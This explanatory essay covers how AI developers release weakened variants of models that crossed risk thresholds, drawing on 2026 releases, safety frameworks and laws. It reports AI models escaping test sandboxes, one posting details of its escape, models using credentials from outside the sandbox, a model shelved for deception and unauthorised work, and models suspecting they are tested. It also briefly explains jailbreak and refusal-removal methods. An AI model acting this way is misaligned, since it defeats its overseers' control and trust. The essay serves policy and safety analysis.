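# Releasing weakened versions of AI models that crossed a risk threshold

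## The basic terms: models, risk thresholds and safeguards

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish policies naming abilities they consider too dangerous to release freely, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. When a model reaches one of these risk thresholds, the company can hold it back until its safeguards are strong enough. It can also release a weakened or more restricted version and keep the original for its own staff or a few vetted customers.

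By late 2026 the weakened release was common practice. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong protections around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that Google offers vetted security workers its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual limits on cyber work. An earlier case dates from February 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI then released progressively larger versions, and the full model that November.

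How much safer a weakened model is depends on exactly what the developer weakened. Readers need to know roughly what a model is to understand this.

### Weights and training

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and runs those lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a long answer takes thousands of rounds. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld in 2019 had 1.5 billion weights. Today's leading models are almost certainly far larger, though their makers rarely publish the figure.

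A model's weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, a computer adjusts them using an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the computer adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly. If θ stands for all the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the text, the computer searches for the θ that minimizes the sum of −log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. The sum is small when the model assigns high probability to the text people wrote.

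A model needs some knowledge of virology to predict the next line of a virology paper well, so it learns dangerous information along with everything else. That information is spread across weights that serve many other purposes, so an engineer cannot remove it by simply deleting one part of the file.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues the text it receives. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training is usually when a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make a model more dangerous by teaching it to carry out long jobs with software tools,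 which can include attacking a computer network. Shao reported that OpenAI trains its special models for security professionals both to improve their cyber skills and to make them refuse less often.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further, usually on a small, specialised set of examples. Much of post-training is fine-tuning by the developer, but customers can also do it if the developer offers the service, as can anyone who has the weights. It costs a tiny fraction as much as pretraining. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of notes. Someone else might fine-tune one on compliant answers to dangerous questions and gradually remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

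### Who holds the weights

Most people who use a leading model never have its weights, which sit on the servers of the developer or of a cloud company that works with it. Users send in text through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Models offered only in this way have closed weights. After release, the developer can still put a filter in front of the model, monitor traffic for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. By November it was testing an alternative with some business customers, in which automated monitoring runs on records that the customer stores.

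A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its LLaMA models, gives up nearly all of this. Open-weight models are often not fully open source, since the developer may keep the training data and training code private. Users run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight, and can remove any filter that came with it or fine-tune it as they like. The developer can stop offering the file but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A filter on the company's servers therefore gives no protection once the weights are public. If the weights never contained the dangerous ability, the copies won't have it either, unless somebody trains it in. Closed weights stay closed only as long as nobody steals them, so safety policies usually include computer security as well as limits on use.

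Developers have also built a middle tier, in which the model stays on the company's servers and approved customers face fewer restrictions. OpenAI's version, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red adds simulated attacks on systems that the customer has permission to test.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

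A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer commits to test its most capable models for certain dangerous abilities, and to strengthen its protections when a model reaches a stated level of those abilities. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write these documents themselves, apply them to their own models and can revise them.

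A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model could do, either by itself or for a determined person, regardless of how people ordinarily use it. In biology, the usual measure is uplift, meaning help toward serious harm that a person could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" level in biology at a model that gives a novice, someone with only basic technical training, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A person who has taken a few undergraduate laboratory courses may find a fair amount of theory online and still fail at the lab work. Testers want to find out whether the model would help that person overcome those failures.

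The cyber example is a step higher on OpenAI's scale, at the level named "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, and a model that meets either one has reached the threshold. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits) without human help. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish when given only the goal. A model that only explains published flaws to a skilled attacker, who then does the rest, meets neither condition.

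Deciding whether a model has reached such a level takes judgement. Developers combine automatic tests with trials in which human experts try to draw out the model's full abilities. One known weakness of the automatic tests is contamination, where the model may have seen the answers in training because they were on the internet. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new test from 20 flaws that had become known more recently. Often a developer cannot show convincingly that a model is below a capability threshold, so it treats the model as above the threshold as a precaution. An over-threshold model is one that its developer has judged to have reached a capability threshold or treats as if it had.

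A developer can usually still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it must have stronger protections in place first. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its protections were sufficient. For a model at the Critical cyber level, OpenAI says the protections must cover both misuse by malicious people and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. OpenAI adds that the danger of unauthorised actions also applies to its own internal work with the model, so a company does not avoid that danger by declining to release the model.

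### System cards

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages and described how an early version got out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a fairly typical range of topics. It has chapters on the training data, the company's internal use of the models, dangerous abilities in three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself), and the safeguards, including the kinds of attack that OpenAI designed them to resist.

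A system card is a developer's account of its own product, so readers should not treat it as an independent assessment, though outsiders sometimes take part in the testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a research non-profit, were among those that examined the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. It also reports that the output of both versions included suspicions of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, a problem that remains whoever does the testing.

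### Safeguards, jailbreaks and elicitation

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model's dangerous abilities less likely to do harm. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: training the model to refuse, using classifiers (separate systems that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones), and later reviewing records to act against abusers. Safeguards also get in the way of honest users, because a security professional testing a company's defences may ask the same question as a criminal.

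A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its classifiers to allow what they should block, for example by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests, so finding one can give access to a whole subject. Anthropic thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

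Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, using better instructions, software tools, many attempts and sometimes extra training. Without it, a model may score low only because the testers did not try very hard. Settings also affect the results. OpenAI notes that it used Daybreak Blue access, which is less restricted than what ordinary users get, for its published Astra results on the newer attack-writing test.

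Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. A model that declines every question in a virology exam scores zero, however much virology its weights contain. Developers therefore test a helpful-only version, which lacks the refusal training and attempts whatever the testers ask. They may also switch off the classifiers. Anthropic disabled the safeguards on Opus 5.5, a model for general use, when it measured how many of 1,829 already published software flaws its models could find again. Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The 81.3% figure measures Opus 5.5's underlying ability, whereas members of the public would use the model with its safeguards on.

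### The releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. It then released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to the general public before June. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, but an export-control order that month led it to suspend access to both, which it later restored. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI announced the same day that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold, and on 3 September it began rolling the model out to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to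 follow. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers; the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High, a lower level, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. During training, it had deliberately limited how much the underlying model improved at certain kinds of AI research. On 17 November OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour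 follows human intentions and values). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

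## What counts as a reduced variant, and the argument for releasing one

Several of the 2026 releases were reduced variants. A reduced variant is a version of a model that a developer releases in place of the full model and that gives users less of its dangerous ability. The full model is the model as trained, with no safeguards blocking its abilities. Only dangerous ability counts, so a variant that writes essays and repairs spreadsheets as well as the full model is still reduced if it won't help anyone break into a power company's network.

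### Where the reduction sits

A developer can reduce a model's abilities by changing its weights, changing its trained behaviour, adding a separate filter, or removing features from the product. The choice determines what an outsider would have to do to get an ability back.

A variant has a missing capability if its weights do not contain the dangerous ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI developers, lists three ways to do this: filtering the training data, removing knowledge after training (unlearning), and using the full model to train a narrower one (distillation). The capability can be only partly missing. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related data and exercises from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and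 exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The ability can also return if a user puts the missing knowledge into a prompt or fine-tunes the model on it, or if the model pieces together a dangerous method from harmless material.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but leaves the ability in its weights. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current methods change surface behaviour without altering the underlying abilities. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo the refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen request-and-answer pairs. An attacker who cannot fine-tune the model can still try rephrasing the request or splitting it into steps.

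A classifier runs outside the model, so the developer doesn't have to change the weights. The developer can add a fallback that sends blocked requests to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, so its users get the newest model on most subjects and an older one on a few. The developer can also change what the classifier blocks from one release to the next. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before.

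The developer can also leave features out of the product, such as image uploads, spoken answers or a connection to outside software. A model with no network access may still write a working attack, but the user has to run it, work out why any attempt failed and come back with the error message. A beginner loses a good deal of help this way, and a skilled attacker loses much less.

### Releases that resemble reduced variants

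An older model that stays on sale is not a reduced variant, because it is usually less dangerous than its successor only as a result of being built earlier. It can still be part of a reduced variant, as Opus 4.8 is when it answers the questions that Fable is not allowed to answer.

In a full release with monitoring, every user gets the model's full abilities, and the developer relies on finding misuse in its records and closing accounts. An attacker gets at least some answers before their account is closed.

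Vetted access limits who may use a model. For example, only selected Daybreak Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber. A single product can combine vetted access with reduction. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. Those researchers would have had the full model for biology and a reduced variant for cybersecurity.

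Some cases are harder to place:

- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, yet Fable 5 is a reduced variant, because its classifiers give users less of the dangerous ability.
- Opus 4.7, a sibling of Mythos Preview, qualifies to the extent that Anthropic succeeded in its experiments to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. It is also less capable in general, so part of the gap may owe nothing to those experiments.
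- GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI launched just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, does not qualify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* presents it as an upgrade to the earlier GPT-6 Sol, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* attributes the shelving to deception and to work outside authorised limits, not to a capability threshold.
- Business customers without vetting can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. If they cannot put requests of their own to the model, they have a reduced variant made by withholding a feature.

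### The release argument

Engineers in other industries use safety cases to justify dangerous systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability safety case) or that safeguards prevent misuse even though the model has it (a control safety case).

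A developer can make an inability case for a variant that lacks a capability. Under the standard in *Safety Cases* (2024), the system must be unable to cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. Fable 5 cannot meet that standard, because on such a server it could run without its classifiers and would then have all the abilities of Mythos 5. Variants that depend on refusals, classifiers or withheld features therefore need a control case.

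*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a control case for one model with safeguards around it. A developer that releases a reduced variant has a further problem, since it must also answer for the full model it keeps. The release argument covers both:

1. The danger behind the capability threshold comes from what outsiders can get from the model.
2. The variant gives them no more than a model already judged acceptable.
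3. This stays true against determined adversaries.
4. Tests that outsiders can trust show it.
5. The developer keeps the full model, which still exists, safe by other means.

Therefore the developer may release the variant without a halt.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1, that the danger lies in what outsiders can get, fits thresholds about misuse. A would-be poisoner who gets no help from a model is no more dangerous because it exists. The premise fails for thresholds about what a model does by itself or for its own developer. The Frontier Model Forum counts AI systems that improve themselves or carry out AI research among the main severe risks, and neither requires a public release. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate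 was for an internal model that Anthropic had not released, so restricting Fable could not have lowered it.

Premise 2 compares the variant with a model already judged acceptable, which is stricter than comparing it with the full model. Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse on the cyber test than the version without the measures, but The Indian Express reports that it still outperformed its predecessor. If that predecessor is the accepted model, the premise is false for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's stated aim was less strict, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would push the absolute frontier of cyber ability outward. A fallback seems to make the premise easier to meet because an accepted model answers the blocked requests, but the classifier still has to block the right ones. A series of harmless-looking questions that all reach the stronger model could add up to more help than the accepted model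 would give.

The accepted model may also have been a poor choice, or the standard may drift. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that baselines which move with the market can produce "risk creep". If a developer accepts variants that are each 5% more dangerous, on some measure, than the last, the danger grows by about 63% after ten releases (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses this sort of moving baseline. According to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, from the technology site IT之家, DeepSeek may publish the weights of any model that is less capable than the strongest open-weight model then available, so each stronger open model, from any company, raises the ceiling.

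Premise 3, about determined adversaries, is false if a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, if a little fine-tuning restores a missing capability, or if someone steals weights whose abilities were held back only by a filter. Anthropic already accepts that it probably cannot rule out universal jailbreaks. For a classifier-based variant, the premise therefore weakens to the claim that the developer will notice and repair a broken safeguard before the risk rises above the threshold. *An Example Safety Case* uses one month for this reaction time, as an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's own conservative estimate. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot repair the copies, so the reduction has to hold from the start. DeepSeek's policy reflects this by requiring it to test weights without guardrails before publishing them, if the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model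 but falls short of the world's best.

Premise 4 requires tests that outsiders can trust. According to *Safety Cases*, testers making an inability case first list ways in which people or the AI system could cause a disaster. They then design simpler proxy tasks that any system capable of the real plans could also do, and fine-tune the model to bring out its best performance on them. The result is worthless if the proxy tasks are harder than the real plans, if the fine-tuning falls short, or if users think of strategies that the testers missed. Testers are unlikely to find the best possible scaffolding (the software built around a model to help it with a task), and users will have much longer to look.

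Even sound tests may not persuade anyone if only the developer ran them. Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's two scores. Outside organisations did examine the model underlying Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, but a test of that model does not by itself show how well Fable's classifiers hold up. Informed people had already disagreed about Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic took it offline to comply with a US government directive. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, who had reviewed an analysis of research by Amazon and found no risk in Fable that other public models lacked. He said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. The published tests had not settled which side was right about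 the risk.

Premise 5, that the developer keeps the full model safe, is false if thieves can take the weights, if an employee or approved customer misuses the model, or if the model itself acts without permission. Anthropic tested for unauthorised action in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If a developer removes the dangerous material before its only training run, there is no full model to keep safe.

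### The case for and against such releases

The main argument for releasing reduced variants is that most people don't want anything dangerous from them. Anthropic said that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. If Anthropic had withheld the model to prevent misuse, Stripe would have lost that benefit despite having no part in the misuse. The benefit is smallest for biologists and security workers, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most biology and chemistry requests, and Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate some users.

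Defenders gain too, but the most impressive results come from full models. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla said that in its own searches for flaws, Mythos 5.2 achieved roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1. These results are good arguments for vetted access to full models. A reduced variant can reach more defenders, because organisations that will never pass vetting can still use it to check their own code. Moonshot makes this point about open-weight models and old software that receives little attention.

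Developers can also test new safeguards on a weaker model, where a failure would do less harm. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber requests, intending to use what it learned to prepare a broad release of models as capable as Mythos. It launched Fable 5 less than two months later. Such a trial is a good way to learn how often the blocks frustrate honest users, but a weaker test of resistance to attack, because criminals have less reason to spend weeks trying to get past the safeguards on a model that is less useful to them.

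The case against releasing a reduced variant starts with the fact that the full model remains on the developer's servers, however safe the variant is. Its weights are still worth stealing, and the developer can still use it to build a more dangerous successor. Releasing the variant may even make this worse, because income from it weakens the strong financial reason to stop short of a threshold that a developer would have if it could sell nothing after crossing it.

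The developer also chooses the threshold, the accepted model and most of the tests, then decides whether it has passed, with a great deal of money depending on the answer. thezvi says Anthropic's marginal threshold decisions ultimately come down to "vibes", because the company gathers data, sees the scores go up, and then judges whether they have gone up enough. He thinks this mostly produces good decisions, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but he wanted the company to state what score would have crossed it. Unless that score is fixed beforehand, an outsider cannot tell whether the company judged the results carefully or chose the answer that suited it.

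Refusing to release the variant would not fully resolve either objection, because the full model would stay on the same servers under the same company's control. A halt removes the danger posed by the full model only if it also stops the company from using that model and training its successor.

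## Whether safety frameworks and laws judge the model or the variant

Suppose a company trains a model that could guide a chemistry student to a working nerve agent, and then blocks all such questions in the version it sells. The model is still over the threshold by Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards, because both define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. The company's obligations depend on how the harm could happen. Blocking the questions stops a customer who wants a nerve agent, but not a thief who copies the weights, and it doesn't affect whether the model might sabotage the company's own research. Premise 1 of the release argument, that the danger comes from what outsiders can get from the model, therefore fits some thresholds much better than others.

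METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are especially useful for testing the premise because both companies applied them in 2026 to models that had crossed a risk threshold, then released those models with restrictions.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

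Anthropic's policy used to put more weight on the model itself. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Releasing a weakened variant could have helped Anthropic keep the promise about deployment, but not the one about training. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the industry, which the company will not commit to following alone.

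Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe and use it.

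CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deliver such a weapon, but would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, a pool of perhaps a few hundred specialists, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps the accepted risk from creeping up, as it would if each model were compared with whatever else is on the market.

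Both definitions describe the abilities of "AI systems", with no exception for abilities that customers cannot access. But Anthropic's recommended response takes account of who can access them. At CB-1, it thinks a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. A reduced variant addresses only the risk from products, so the developer has to deal with theft separately. At CB-2, the same argument has to hold against much stronger attackers, which Anthropic thinks would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

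Anthropic applied these definitions to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. It based the threshold decisions in its *System Card* (2026) for the pair on Mythos 5, the version with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, so it treated the model as though it had. It decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but Anthropic thought it could probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

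Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology even though it judged the underlying model to be below CB-2. It was right to reduce risk even below the threshold. The classifiers did not stop anyone from getting Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities by other means, such as stealing the weights. Anthropic conceded that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of doing so if it made a determined attempt. It did not think such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models then on general sale. Comparing the risk with that of other current models is open to risk creep, which the 2023 baseline avoids.

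Anthropic also revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, on 26 May, two weeks before it launched the two models. It said the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. Anyone comparing two models' results against CB-2 therefore needs to know which version of the policy applied to each. The timing does not show that Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold.

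### Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research

Anthropic's other two thresholds fit premise 1 badly. One covers misaligned AI systems (those pursuing aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceptively enough to make serious sabotage plausible. The sabotage would have to substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

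Whether a model meets this threshold therefore depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Weights on a disconnected disk would not meet it, but the same weights could if Anthropic used them to train and test their successors. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, and it considers the threshold applicable to Mythos 5. The recommended response is a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage, and blocking the public's questions about viruses adds almost nothing to that argument.

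The remaining threshold covers automated research, and Anthropic currently assesses it only for research on AI itself. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic compares the new speed with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

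Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one year, which is a demanding standard because improvements in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed brings a gain of about 9² = 81. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this. In July Anthropic also specified that it does not count the threshold as met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. The earlier wording had left this case open.

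A company can meet this threshold without any particular model meeting it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a 10 November filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, gave Anthropic's uncertain view that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true. Releasing a weaker form of Mythos 5.2 would not have changed Anthropic's decision, because that decision did not depend on what the model could do.

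Outside reviewers may also disagree with a developer about when a model crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR had access to extensive non-public data, so the disagreement cannot be explained by METR relying only on the published report.

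Crossing this threshold can require a delay that a reduced variant would not avoid. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. While the promise applies, selling a weaker version would at most address the concern about deployment, not the concern about development.

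Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they have to cover an unreleased model only if its risks of misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models already covered. A greater ability to help make weapons is not enough by itself. This rule is consistent with premise 1 as long as the weights stay secure.

### Cyber thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

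The *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyber attacks, even though cyber ability was central to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers them. The company describes it as a tiered system for judging models' abilities in cyber offence, in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and in sabotage and loss of control. Both documents use the same definitions of CB-1 and CB-2.

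Anthropic's cyber tiers describe what a model could do, whereas the categories that Fable 5's classifiers use describe what a particular user is trying to do with it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber activity into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means work that could help either an attacker or a defender. If Anthropic moved a kind of request from "low-risk" to "prohibited", Fable 5 would give users less help, but the underlying model would stay in the same tier.

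OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers cyber ability. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical, which is for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. Astra went further in tests led by experts. It found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

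OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that it judges the trained model, whether or not it has released anything. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which had not yet gone on sale. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, which OpenAI says calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Planning a weaker public version would therefore not have postponed the development safeguards.

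The release decision still depends partly on what the public can do with the model. At the Critical level, OpenAI's safeguards must cover two dangers, misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI can address misuse by giving ordinary users a version that refuses to attack hardened systems and reserving the advanced cyber abilities for approved testers. Restricting what users may request addresses unauthorised actions by the model much less directly.

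These rules still depend on how a company interprets its own wording. ARI, a US advocacy group, cites an allegation that ambiguous language in OpenAI's framework let the company put deployment ahead of the framework's protections when GPT-5.3-Codex triggered the High level for cyber. Even if the allegation is wrong, a reduced variant gives a company more opportunities to interpret its framework this way, because it can describe a safeguard on the variant as though it also addressed the full model.

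For each threshold, the table shows what a developer would gain by releasing a reduced variant and what it would still have to do about the full model it kept.

| Threshold | What the developer judges | What a reduced variant can address | What remains for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | The model's ability to help make weapons | Misuse through the company's products | Protection of the weights against theft |
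| Anthropic: misaligned AI | The model's abilities, and how much people rely on it | Very little, if the reduction only blocks misuse | A strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage |
| Anthropic: automated research | The models' ability to replace researchers, or the pace of AI progress | Help that the product gives to other AI developers | Control of the company's own use, and strong security |
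| OpenAI: Critical cyber | The model's hacking ability | Attacks by malicious users | Safeguards during development, including against unauthorised actions |

Much of Anthropic's entry in the last column is a recommendation to the industry that the company hopes to follow, while OpenAI presents its safeguards as requirements of its framework.

### What the laws measure

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anthropic supported the law partly because it gives developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The drawback is that how a weakened variant is treated can depend heavily on what the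 developer wrote in its framework.

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and complained that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, the framework Anthropic wrote for regulators is least strict about the full model it keeps, and that is the part of the release argument that customers and outside researchers are least able to check.

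The European Union's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that regulators identify these models mainly by the amount of computation involved, as California also does. The European Commission can designate others because of their capabilities. CMS sees little realistic doubt that Mythos would qualify, since the Act's introductory text mentions offensive cyber abilities.

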